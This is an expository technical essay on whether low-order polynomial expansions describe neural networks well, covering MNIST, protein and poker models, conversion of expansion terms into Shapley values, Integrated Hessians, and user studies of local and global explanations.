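The protein networks of Zamuner and De Los Rios have no terms above second order, because their hidden units square their inputs. Most networks have terms of every order, so anyone who keeps only the first two orders needs to know how much the rest contribute. In published tests, the low orders captured anything from nearly all of a model's behaviour to almost none, depending on the task, how large the weights grew in training, and which inputs the test covers.

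### The digit classifier

Handwritten digits looked like a hard case. A stroke or a loop consists of many pixels, and the two physicists expected that stopping at pairs might be a limitation. They trained their network of 800 tanh units on 50,000 black-and-white images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their weight decay, or penalty on large weights, was 0.01 times the sum of all squared weights and biases. They then classified the images in three ways:

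| Classifier | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 94.8% | 91.4% |
| Expansion up to second order | 90.1% | 90.8% |
| Expansion up to first order | 70.5% | 72.5% |

On held-out images, dropping all terms above the pairwise ones lowers accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, and dropping the pairwise terms as well lowers it by another 18.3. Zamuner and De Los Rios concluded that the first two orders describe the network reasonably well and that the higher orders add the remaining details.

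On the training images, however, the higher orders add 4.7 points. Much of that gain may be specific to those images, which would make the truncation look even better. But the comparison is odd, because both truncated sums do better on held-out images than on training images. For the first-order sum the gap is two points, or about four standard errors or more. A random split should not produce a gap that large, and the paper does not explain it.

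The paper also maps the coefficients. For each digit, one image shows every pixel's first-order score as brightness, and the bright areas resemble the digit. For the 0, they include the ring and the space inside it. A second set of images shows the average digit, with red lines joining the 20 highest-scoring pairs of non-neighbouring pixels. The maps suggest that the network relies on sensible parts of the image, and the maps for the version with four brightness levels look similar. But the 20 pairs, out of 306,936, may account for only a small part of the second order, and the paper does not give their share.

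### What the accuracies leave open

The table compares each classifier with the correct labels, not the truncation with the network. On held-out images the network is wrong 8.6% of the time and the second-order sum 9.2% of the time, so they could disagree on anywhere from 0.6% of the images, if they make the same mistakes wherever possible, to 17.8%, if they never fail on the same image. Morala and colleagues counted agreements for their forest data, and the same count here would give the actual rate. Even full agreement would show only that the same logit is largest in both. A sum that doubled every logit would choose the same digits as the network but give different probabilities.

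The weight decay may also have made the network unusually easy to truncate. With all weights at zero, the network would give every digit a probability of 10%, for an error of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ and no penalty. Training should end with a lower total of error and penalty, so the penalty can't exceed 2.30 and the squared weights can't add up to more than 230. Spread over 636,010 weights and biases, that is a typical size of at most 0.019. If a hidden unit had weights of that size with random signs, an image with 150 white pixels would give it a total input of about 0.23, where tanh is almost a straight line.

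This doesn't prove that every unit stays in that range, because a unit whose weights line up with the shape of a digit can receive a much larger total. The units can't all be close to linear, because then the first order alone would match the network. Still, a strong penalty favours low orders, so a network trained without one might lose more when truncated. Zamuner and De Los Rios report consistent results for other architectures but none for other penalties.

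The experiment also lacks a comparison with softmax regression, whose logits contain only first-order terms. Softmax regression usually reaches about 92% on the greyscale version of these images, roughly the same as the network with 800 hidden units. The 72.5% in the table therefore measures how well the network's own first-order terms work without the rest, and is weak evidence of how well single pixels can predict the digit. One reason for the difference is that softmax regression fits its coefficients to real digits, while the zero-sum gauge averages over random pixel patterns. A task that hardly needs interactions is also a weak test of a method that ignores the higher-order ones.

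### Variance explained by single features

Ferrere and colleagues give figures for a wider range of models. They measure the share of a model's variance, over the inputs in the data, that single-feature terms explain:

| Task | Model | Accuracy of the model | Variance explained by single features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising poisonous mushrooms | Boosted decision trees | 100% | about 100% |
| Recognising a 3 among black-and-white digits | Network with two hidden layers | 97.1% (all digits) | 54% |
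| Predicting the outcome of Connect-4 positions | Random forest | 81.9% | 45% |
| Predicting the winner in the online game Dota 2 | Deep network | 58.7% | 36% |
| Classifying poker hands | Transformer | 98.4% | 0.3% |

Single-feature terms reproduce the trees' output on all 8,124 mushrooms in the data, even though the trees are up to five splits deep and can therefore combine up to five features. The data contain so few of the possible feature combinations that single-feature terms can stand in for interactions, as in the earlier OR example. For a mushroom with a new combination of features, the trees and the sum of single-feature terms could differ.

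For the digits, the decomposed function was the probability of a 3, and the softmax creates interactions even when the logits have none. Suppose the logits of two classes differ by −6, and each of two pixels adds 3 to the difference. The first pixel raises the probability from 0.2% to 4.7%, and the second raises it from 4.7% to 50%, so each pixel's effect on the probability depends on the other. The 54% may therefore understate how much of the logit single pixels explain.

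Adding interactions between nearby pixels improves the description of the digit network. The description explains 77% of the variance with 2,500 terms, 83% with 5,000, and 86% with 10,000. These figures were computed on the same 60,000 images used to fit the coefficients. Some of the improvement is spurious, because 10,000 arbitrary terms would explain about a sixth of the variance of pure noise on that many images. The standard correction lowers the 86% figure to about 83%, so most of the gain is real.

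How good the fit looks on Dota 2 depends heavily on the measure. Ferrere and colleagues also report the mean squared error relative to the mean square of the output, which is only 6% for the single-feature terms. This low error is weak evidence of a good fit, because the two figures together imply that always predicting the model's average output would give an error of about 9%.

### Why poker needs interactions

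The model represents a poker hand as ten features, the rank and suit of each of five cards. Single features explain almost nothing because a card's value depends on the other cards. A hand whose first card is a seven is about as likely to contain a pair as one whose first card is a nine.

Pairs of cards are much more informative. Let $r_i$ be the rank of card $i$, and count the pairs of cards with equal ranks:

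$$M = \sum_{i<j} [r_i = r_j].$$

The number $M$ of pairs of cards with matching rank is a second-order polynomial in the one-hot bits. It is 0 when all ranks differ, 1 for one pair, 2 for two pairs, 3 for three of a kind, 4 for a full house and 6 for four of a kind. Suppose the function to explain is 1 if a hand is worthless (no pair, straight or flush) and 0 otherwise. About half of all hands are worthless. The best function of the form $a + bM$ explains about 71% of the variance over all possible hands. It can't be exact because the function to explain drops from 1 to 0 when $M$ reaches 1 and then stays there, while $a + bM$ keeps falling, so higher-order terms are needed to correct it.

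Some hands depend on all five cards at once. For example, four hearts make a flush only if the fifth card is also a heart. But straights and flushes together make up only 0.6% of hands, so a description that ignores them loses very little explained variance.

### Pairwise copies of protein models

Feinauer and colleagues asked whether neural models of protein families owe their performance to interactions among three or more positions. For each of five families, they trained ArDCA, which predicts each amino acid from those before it in the sequence, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses a sequence into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They then fitted simpler models to the log probabilities that the trained models assigned to sequences. Some of these simpler models had terms only for single positions, and others also had terms for pairs.

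The pairwise copies of ArDCA fitted to uniformly random sequences had typical errors between 1% and 10% of the range of values on the natural test sequences. Fitting them to sequences drawn from ArDCA itself reduced the errors to around 1% or less. The autoencoders were harder to copy, but most errors on test sequences were well below 10% when the copies were fitted to sequences drawn from the autoencoder.

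These percentages make the errors look small because they are relative to the range, which is much wider than the typical spread. For a few thousand normally distributed values, the range is about seven standard deviations. An error of 1% of the range therefore leaves about 0.5% of the variance unexplained, but an error of 10% leaves about half. The improvement from changing the sequences is also evidence that the original models contain higher-order terms. A model with no terms above pairs would yield the same copy from either set of sequences, apart from sampling error.

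The copies also did well at ranking mutations by their measured effects. Pairwise copies fitted to ArDCA's own sequences performed almost exactly like ArDCA. For BRCA1, a protein that suppresses tumours, even the single-position copy did about as well as ArDCA, and both beat EVMutation, a pairwise model trained directly on the natural sequences. Because the single-position copy has no interactions, Feinauer and colleagues think that regularisation and other training choices are a more likely cause of ArDCA's advantage over EVMutation than higher-order interactions are.

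For another protein, SUMO1, the single-position copy of ArDCA predicted better than the original, so the interactions ArDCA had learned made its predictions worse. The autoencoders for SUMO1 also worked best with the strongest weight decay, while those for the protein GAL4 generally did better with less. Feinauer and colleagues speculate that weight decay suppresses interactions, which helps for SUMO1 and hurts for GAL4. If so, the share of a network that low orders capture depends partly on the weight decay its developers chose.

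### Small weights and the order of learning

Trained networks can have weak high-order terms even without a reported penalty on large weights. Bulso and Roudi trained restricted Boltzmann machines on black-and-white MNIST images, starting from small weights and using several activation functions, then computed the resulting interactions among pixels. The typical strength of an interaction fell by a factor of nearly 30 with each additional pixel. For small weights, the leading part of a coefficient of order $s$ contains a product of $s$ weights, so a typical weight of 0.035 explains this decline. When they instead drew larger random weights and made the hidden units harder to activate, strong high-order interactions appeared.

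Weak third-order coefficients can still add up, because there are about 260 times as many triples of pixels as pairs. If each triple coefficient is 0.035 times as large as a typical pair coefficient, the squared triple coefficients sum to about a third of the total for pairs. The small size of a typical triple coefficient is therefore not enough reason alone to drop all the triples, though their effect on the output also depends on the gauge and on whether the terms cancel.

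*Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (di Sarra and Roudi, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that networks learn low-order features first and more complex patterns later. The protein model of Decelle and colleagues is consistent with this, since its three-body interactions emerged only during training. A truncation to low orders might therefore describe a network well early in training and less well later.

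di Sarra and Roudi propose another cause, the activation function. They drew the weights of restricted Boltzmann machines at random and found that with step or ReLU units, low-order interactions nearly always dominated. With exponential units, whose output grows exponentially with their input, high-order interactions became stronger than low-order ones once the weights were large or varied enough.

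They then trained very small machines on a distribution over three bits whose only interaction was a triple of strength about 1, with the bits coded as 0 and 1. Starting from small weights, none of the machines recovered the triple, although weights that reproduce it exist. The machines learned distributions in which the three bits were almost independent. The fit still looks close, because the mismatch, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, was only about 2% of the target's entropy. For a triple of strength exactly 1, three independent bits with the correct averages have a mismatch of 1.9%.

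When training started from larger weights, the machine with exponential units recovered the triple much better, while those with step and ReLU units still learned mostly lower-order terms. These machines have only three visible units, so the results reveal little about large classifiers. But they show that finding mostly low-order terms in a trained network is weak evidence that the data have the same structure.

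### A rare rule

A truncation can explain almost all of a network's variance and still miss something important. Suppose a classifier has many input bits, and its logit is a sum of first- and second-order terms with a variance of 10. The network has also learned one rule, which raises the logit by 10 when ten particular bits are all on. If all inputs are equally likely, the rule applies to one input in 1,024, so it has a variance of

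$$10^2 \times \frac{1}{1024} \times \frac{1023}{1024} \approx 0.098.$$

The first two orders explain about 99.1% of the total variance, but they miss most of the rule's effect. When all ten bits are on, the rule adds 10 to the log-odds of the class, which multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. In the zero-sum gauge, the rule has 1,024 equal coefficients, of which only 56 are constant, first-order or second-order. With all ten bits on, the truncated sum therefore adds about 0.55 to the log-odds instead of 10.

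Weighting inputs by how often they occur helps if the rule applies to real cases. If the ten bits are all on in 5% of real cases, the rule has a variance of 4.75, and a truncation that misses it no longer looks accurate. If the combination never occurs in the data, the rule has no effect on the measured variance, however much such an input would change the network's output.

The largest error of a truncation is therefore worth reporting along with the average. A test on 3,000 random inputs has about a 95% chance of including the ten-bit combination at least once, and an error of more than 9 would stand out. This works only for fairly short rules. A 30-bit rule applies to about one random input in a billion, so random tests would almost certainly miss it.

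### Training a low-order model directly

If the first two orders are enough, one could skip the network and train a second-order polynomial. Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, show that this is practical even with many features. Instead of giving every pair its own coefficient, they write the polynomial as

$$P(\mathbf x) = b + \mathbf u\cdot\mathbf x + \sum_{k=1}^{r} \lambda_k\,(\mathbf u_k\cdot\mathbf x)^2 .$$

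Training adjusts the constant $b$, the vectors $\mathbf u$ and $\mathbf u_k$, and the numbers $\lambda_k$. The 278 features form 38,503 pairs, but each squared term needs only 279 numbers. For inputs of 0 and 1, the model is a network with a hidden layer of squaring units, much like the RAS networks.

On six of the seven main tasks, the second-order models matched a deep network or came within a quarter of a percentage point of it. One task was to identify 200 bird species from 278 attributes, such as beak shape, that another network had extracted from photographs. A first-order model reached 74.5% accuracy, the second-order polynomial 77.9% and the deep network 76.8%. The pair terms did not seem to make the model harder to follow. Participants who saw the seven most important terms for a prediction correctly guessed which of two species the model had chosen 71% of the time for the polynomial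 and 67% for a linear model.

The exception was the forest data that Morala and colleagues also used. The deep network reached 97% accuracy on it, but second-order polynomials reached only about 77%. Third-order models did better, and a larger one reached 94%, so the task seems to require interactions among at least three features. This casts doubt on the earlier result that a second-order polynomial agreed with a network on 99.3% of test plots. If that network had been 97% accurate, the polynomial would have been at least 96% accurate. More likely, the limit on the network's weights had kept it from learning the higher-order structure.

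The best choice can also depend on the size of the model. In Bulso and Roudi's experiments, a machine restricted to pairwise interactions gave held-out digit images a higher probability than the other machines did when the hidden layer had fewer than about 400 units. With larger layers, the machine with exponential units, which can represent interactions of all orders, did best.

For a new classifier, it often makes sense to try a low-order polynomial first. But this doesn't help someone who has to understand a network already in use, because a polynomial trained on the same data is a different model and can reach the same accuracy while relying on other features. Expanding the network describes the network itself, and comparing the truncated sum with the network's output shows how much the description leaves out.

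A low-order model extracted from a trained network can be better than one trained directly. For BRCA1, the pairwise model extracted from ArDCA predicted the effects of mutations better than EVMutation, although both contain only single-position and pair terms. Feinauer and colleagues suggest training ArDCA before extracting a pairwise model from it, because direct training of pairwise models is generally only approximate for sequences of realistic length.

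## One polynomial for all inputs compared with explanations of single predictions

A polynomial expansion describes what a network does on every input. It can also help explain a single prediction, which is often what people want, because a short formula converts its terms into Shapley values, a common way of dividing a prediction among the features. Having one description for all inputs is mainly useful for questions about many inputs at once, and its advantages shrink as the number of features and categories grows.

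### What three methods measure at one input

The network $f = 2\tanh(x_1+x_2+x_3)$ from earlier sections outputs 1.990 when all three bits are on. Since the bits play identical roles, any sensible method gives them equal scores, but the size of the score depends on the method:

| Method | What it measures | Score of each bit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change in the bit, per unit of change | 0.020 |
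| Local linear fit | Slope of a linear model fitted to variants of the input | 0.06 to 0.60 |
| Shapley value | Average effect of switching the bit on, over all orders of switching on the three bits | 0.663 |

The gradient is small because the hidden unit is close to its maximum. This makes the bits look unimportant, although switching all of them off would lower the output to 0. Bits can't change by tiny amounts, and switching off one of them lowers the output by 0.062.

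LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is the best-known local linear fit. It generates variants of the input, runs the network on them, and fits a linear model that gives more weight to variants close to the original. The user has to decide how local the explanation should be. The slope for each bit is 0.60 if all eight inputs count equally, but falls to 0.06 if only the closest variants count.

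Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. All features start at a baseline value, here 0, and switch to their actual values one at a time in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature switches. In the example, the first bit to switch on adds 1.523, the second 0.405 and the third 0.062. Each bit is equally likely to be first, second or third, so its Shapley value is the average of these numbers, 0.663. The three Shapley values add up to 1.990, the difference between the output and the baseline output. The other two methods don't guarantee that their values add up to this difference.

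### From terms to Shapley values

Computing Shapley values directly takes a run for every subset of the features. An expansion makes this unnecessary. For a given input, let $v(S)$ be the output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. Möbius inversion writes it as a sum of terms,

$$v(S) = \sum_{A\subseteq S} w(A),$$

where $w(A)$ is the expansion's term for the set of features $A$ at this input.

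Now let the features switch in random order. The term $w(A)$ enters the sum at the moment when the last feature in $A$ switches, so that feature gets all the credit for it. Each feature in $A$ is equally likely to be the last. On average, then, each gets an equal share, and the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{A\ni i} \frac{w(A)}{|A|}.$$

In the example, each bit belongs to one single-bit term, two pairs and the triple:

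$$1.523 + \frac{-1.118}{2} + \frac{-1.118}{2} + \frac{0.776}{3} = 0.663 .$$

The same terms explain every other input without running the network again. When only the first two bits are on, each gets $1.523 - 1.118/2 = 0.964$, and the third gets 0.

This also shows why explanations of similar inputs differ. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) notes that users often find explanations of single predictions more intuitive than global ones, but that single-prediction explanations can differ for nearly identical inputs, which can reduce trust. In the example, switching off the third bit raises the Shapley value of the first from 0.663 to 0.964. The first bit loses its shares of one pair term and of the triple, which were −0.559 and 0.259. Its other terms stay the same.

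Choosing a gauge amounts to choosing a baseline, so an explanation without a stated baseline is as ambiguous as a coefficient without a stated gauge. In the zero-sum gauge, the baseline is the average over all inputs, and each bit gets $0.299 - 0.183 + 0.097/3 = 0.149$. The three values add up to the difference between 1.990 and the average output, 1.543.

Leaving out terms changes the Shapley values too. Without the triple, the zero-vector expansion gives each bit 0.405 instead of 0.663.

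Shapley values don't determine the polynomial's terms. For example, exclusive OR equals $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. When both bits are on, each bit's Shapley value is $1 - 2/2 = 0$, the same as when both are off. Only the polynomial shows that, when both are on, each bit's share of the interaction cancels its own effect.

### Comparisons with KernelSHAP and attention rollout

Ferrere and colleagues compared Shapley values from their expansion with those from KernelSHAP, a standard method that estimates them by regression. They used two data sets that contain every combination of categories, so the features are independent and the two methods should agree. Car Evaluation rates cars on six features, with 1,728 combinations, and Nursery ranks nursery-school applications on eight, with 12,960. The models were a random forest and a small neural network. Computing the full expansion and the Shapley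 values took 0.5 seconds for the first and 54 seconds for the second.

KernelSHAP used 200 background inputs to fill in features that had not yet switched to their actual values. The mean squared difference between the methods was below 0.01 for 54 of the 64 combinations of feature and class, and the largest were 0.029 for Car Evaluation and 0.044 for Nursery. Ferrere and colleagues regard this as confirmation, but if the outputs are probabilities, as in their other experiments, the two largest values correspond to typical differences of 0.17 and 0.21. A random background of 200 inputs would normally cause errors of only a few hundredths, so this background may have been unrepresentative, and the experiment is weaker confirmation than the mathematics.

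Like the sparse Fourier method of Gorji and colleagues, the expansion requires its main computation only once and can then explain the prediction for any input. For example, the expansion of the digit network explains the probability that the network assigns to a 3 when the image shows an 8. Pixels on the right, where the two digits overlap, raise this probability, and pixels on the left that close the loops of the 8 lower it.

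Ferrere and colleagues used the poker model to compare Shapley values with attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of a transformer's successive layers to estimate how much each input contributes. To compute the Shapley values, they kept 5,000 functions and divided the unexplained remainder equally among the ten features. They then averaged the absolute values over the data. By this measure, ranks were about ten times as important as suits, while attention rollout spread importance much more evenly.

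The first result fits the rules of poker, where suits rarely change the value of a hand. Spreading the remainder equally can't have produced the gap, since that brings the scores for ranks and suits closer together. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to attention rollout, which tracks the flow of information inside the network. The network has to use the suits to rule out a flush, even when they don't affect the hand's value.

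### Interactions at one input

Some methods measure interactions for a single prediction without a global expansion. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced Integrated Hessians, which extends an earlier method called Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline $\mathbf x'$ to the input $\mathbf x$ and adds up the gradients along the way:

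$$\phi_i(\mathbf x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\mathbf x' + t(\mathbf x-\mathbf x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt .$$

The score $\phi_i$ is itself a function of the input, so one can apply the method to it again. This gives a number $\Gamma_{ij}$ for how much feature $j$ contributes to the importance of feature $i$. For two different features,

$$\Gamma_{ij}(\mathbf x) = (x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\,\frac{\partial^2 f(\mathbf x'+st(\mathbf x-\mathbf x'))}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,ds\,dt .$$

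All these numbers, including each feature's own $\Gamma_{ii}$, add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.

Janizek and colleagues used the method to compare two models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. For the sentence "this movie was not bad", a transformer predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence, and a simpler convolutional network predicted a negative one with 97.6% confidence. The transformer had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", while the convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as one between "movie" and "bad". These interactions explain why the models disagreed on that sentence, but they don't show whether the convolutional network mishandles negation in general.

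The method scales well because software can compute the second derivatives in parallel. In a test on 1,000 inputs, it was slower than some alternatives when there were few features but faster when there were many. With 500 features, estimating an interaction index based on Shapley values by sampling would have taken about 1,000 hours.

For categorical inputs, however, the method has two drawbacks. First, it credits part of an interaction to the individual features. For the product $x_1x_2$ with both bits on and a baseline of zero, $\Gamma_{12}$, $\Gamma_{21}$, $\Gamma_{11}$ and $\Gamma_{22}$ are each 1/4. The method therefore attributes half the output to the bits' own effects, although neither bit alone changes the output. The zero-vector expansion attributes the whole output to the pair.

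Second, the result depends on the network's behavior at inputs between 0 and 1, which never occur. The ReLU unit $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$ equals $x_1x_2$ on all four binary inputs. Its second derivatives are zero except at the kink, where $x_1+x_2=1$, so Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation before computing them. As this approximation approaches ReLU, $\Gamma_{12}$ tends to $\tfrac14\ln 2 \approx 0.17$, while its value for $x_1x_2$ is 0.25. Two networks that give the same output on every possible input can therefore receive different interaction scores.

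### Questions about all inputs

An expansion is most useful for questions about more than one prediction, such as whether an interaction is systematic. A pair coefficient in the zero-sum gauge is an average over all inputs, and the higher-order terms that contain the pair show how its interaction varies. Learning this from explanations of single predictions would require many explanations and a way to combine them.

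Expansions also make it easier to compare models. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of a model's outputs, so subtracting one model's coefficients from another's gives the expansion of the difference between their outputs. In the zero-sum gauge, the squared differences between coefficients show which features and interactions account for most of the disagreement, whereas a count of conflicting predictions shows only how often the models disagree.

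The polynomial can sometimes also be used to check a rule for every input. Suppose a DNA classifier has two classes and only first-order terms, and someone wants to know whether every sequence with a G in position 1 gets class 1. They can fix the G and choose the letter least favourable to class 1 at every other position. If the result is still class 1, the rule holds for all sequences. This doesn't work with pair terms, because the least favourable letter at one position can depend on the letters at others. Finding the worst case is then NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every such polynomial.

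In a first-order classifier, a feature's coefficients show whether it affects the score, but checking whether it ever changes the predicted class can be hard. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proved that this second problem is coNP-complete, and therefore probably intractable in the worst case. For example, suppose a classifier predicts class 1 when $10x_1 + 10x_2 + x_3 - 5$ is at least zero. The third bit has a coefficient of 1, but it never changes the class because the other two bits never bring the sum close enough to zero. With many features, it is hard to find out whether any combination of the others does.

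Whether global explanations are harder to compute than local ones depends on the model and the kind of explanation. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied sufficient sets, which are sets of features whose values determine the prediction whatever the other features are. For ReLU networks, finding the smallest set for one input belongs to a higher complexity class than finding the smallest set that works for all inputs. A single input can have exponentially many minimal sets, while the network as a whole has only one, which contains every feature that can ever change the prediction. For linear classifiers, the global problem is harder, because one can read each feature's contribution to a particular prediction directly from its weight.

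A set that works for all inputs often contains nearly every feature, which makes it a poor explanation. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore examined a looser version, in which the prediction only has to stay the same with a chosen average probability. For a fixed data set, it is possible to find in polynomial time a global set from which no feature can be removed, even for neural networks, whereas the corresponding problem for a single input is NP-hard. The global problem is easier because fixing one more feature never lowers the average probability, but it can lower the probability for a single input. These results concern sets of features, so they don't show that computing polynomial coefficients is easy.

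### What people can use

Few studies have compared how well people understand local and global explanations, as *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) points out. In one that did, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether an image classifier would label each of 40 pictures a zebra. Some also saw how much concepts such as stripes influenced the classifier:

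| Explanation shown | Participants | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% |
| Global only | 28 | 65% |
| Global and local | 23 | 82% |

The global explanations didn't help by themselves, but the task favoured local ones because it concerned individual pictures, many of them unusual. No group received only local explanations, so the study doesn't show whether the global ones added anything to the local ones. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites evidence from a recommendation system that the two kinds together are better than either alone.

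*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations of heart-disease predictions on 49 people, most of them under 30. A local explanation gave the rule that applied to one patient, and a global one listed all the rules for high risk. Participants rated the two as about equally understandable. But when asked which features the model used, they got 7% of the features wrong after a simple local explanation and 19% wrong after a simple global one. For harder explanations, they got 13% and 30% wrong. The global task was also harder, because participants had to identify every feature in the tree instead of only those that applied to one patient. Still, people's confidence in a global explanation is a poor guide to whether they have understood it.

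Neither experiment used polynomials, which can be much longer than a list of rules. Up to second order, the expansion of the digit network has more than 300,000 terms per class, and in the zero-sum gauge all of them can contribute to the score of any image. That is too many to read, so people need summaries, such as the Shapley values of the 784 pixels or the few largest terms for a given image. The global polynomial still lets them check how those terms behave in other images.

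A list of the largest terms can be correct and still give a false impression of what matters for an input, because large terms can cancel. In the ten-bit version of the tanh example, the first few orders of the zero-vector expansion are far larger than the output and cancel only in the full sum. Each bit's Shapley value is only 0.2, the sum of its shares of 512 terms. Cancellation is less severe here in the zero-sum gauge, but it can occur in any gauge.

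Large vocabularies cause a different problem, which is the number of coefficients. For texts of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the polynomial has 5 million possible first-order coefficients and about 12 trillion for pairs. Most of those word pairs would never occur at those positions in any text that people write.

The expansion also needs features that mean the same thing in every input. In the sentence "this movie was not bad", the words "not" and "bad" are in positions 4 and 5. Adding one word at the start moves them to positions 5 and 6, where their interaction has a separate coefficient. Similarly, moving a whole image of a digit by one pixel changes which pixel pairs are involved, although the digit looks the same to a person. Protein researchers avoid this problem by aligning related sequences first, but ordinary sentences have no such alignment. Methods that mask parts of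 a single text also avoid it.

### The function and the computation

A complete expansion determines the network's output for every input, but it doesn't show how the network computes that output. A single ReLU unit can compute the AND of two bits, as shown above. Three squaring units can compute it as

$$\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac12x_1^2 - \tfrac12x_2^2 .$$

Both networks have the polynomial $x_1x_2$. Two networks that compute the parity of four bits would also have the same polynomial, even if their intermediate results differed. For example, one could first compute the parity of bits 1 and 2 and the parity of bits 3 and 4, then combine the results. The other could start with bits 1 and 3 and bits 2 and 4.

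This helps when predicting or comparing outputs, because irrelevant differences between networks disappear. But someone who wants to repair a network by changing a few weights, or to know whether it holds information that its output doesn't reveal, has to examine its internals.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) shows what this can look like for small networks. The researchers trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden ReLU units to compute the OR of eight ANDs, each of two different inputs. A pattern in the weights became visible when they placed the two inputs of each AND side by side and looked only at hidden units that raise the output. The two columns of weights in each pair were almost identical. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, both had positive weights into the same six hidden units. A negative bias in these units blocks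 most of the signal unless both inputs are on.

Most hidden units helped compute several ANDs at once. One responded to four, so its activity alone could not show which was true. Each AND used a different combination of units, which let the network distinguish them. Units that lowered the output also helped by responding when only one input of a pair was on.

This pattern let Adler and colleagues recover the formula without running the network. They took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and paired each input with the input whose column of weights correlated most strongly with its own. In tests with ten random formulas per setting, this method almost always identified all the pairs when the network had enough training data to learn the formula well.

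An expansion could find the same pairs without looking at the weights. If the network computed the formula exactly, the zero-vector coefficients would be 1 for the eight pairs joined by an AND and 0 for the other 112. Computing them takes 137 runs of the network. A trained network only approximates the formula, so its coefficients would not be exactly 0 or 1. Also, 17 of the runs have fewer than two inputs on, while every training example had at least two, so the network's response to them may be arbitrary. Inspecting the weights avoids that problem, but the matching method works only because the researchers already knew the formula consisted of pairs.

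The network had 16 hidden units, enough to use a separate one for each of the eight ANDs, but training led to overlapping combinations of units. Adler and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to end in an overlapping arrangement because many more of them exist. Two networks can therefore learn the same formula with different weights. Their expansions would show that they compute the same function, but identifying which hidden units compute each AND would require examining the weights.
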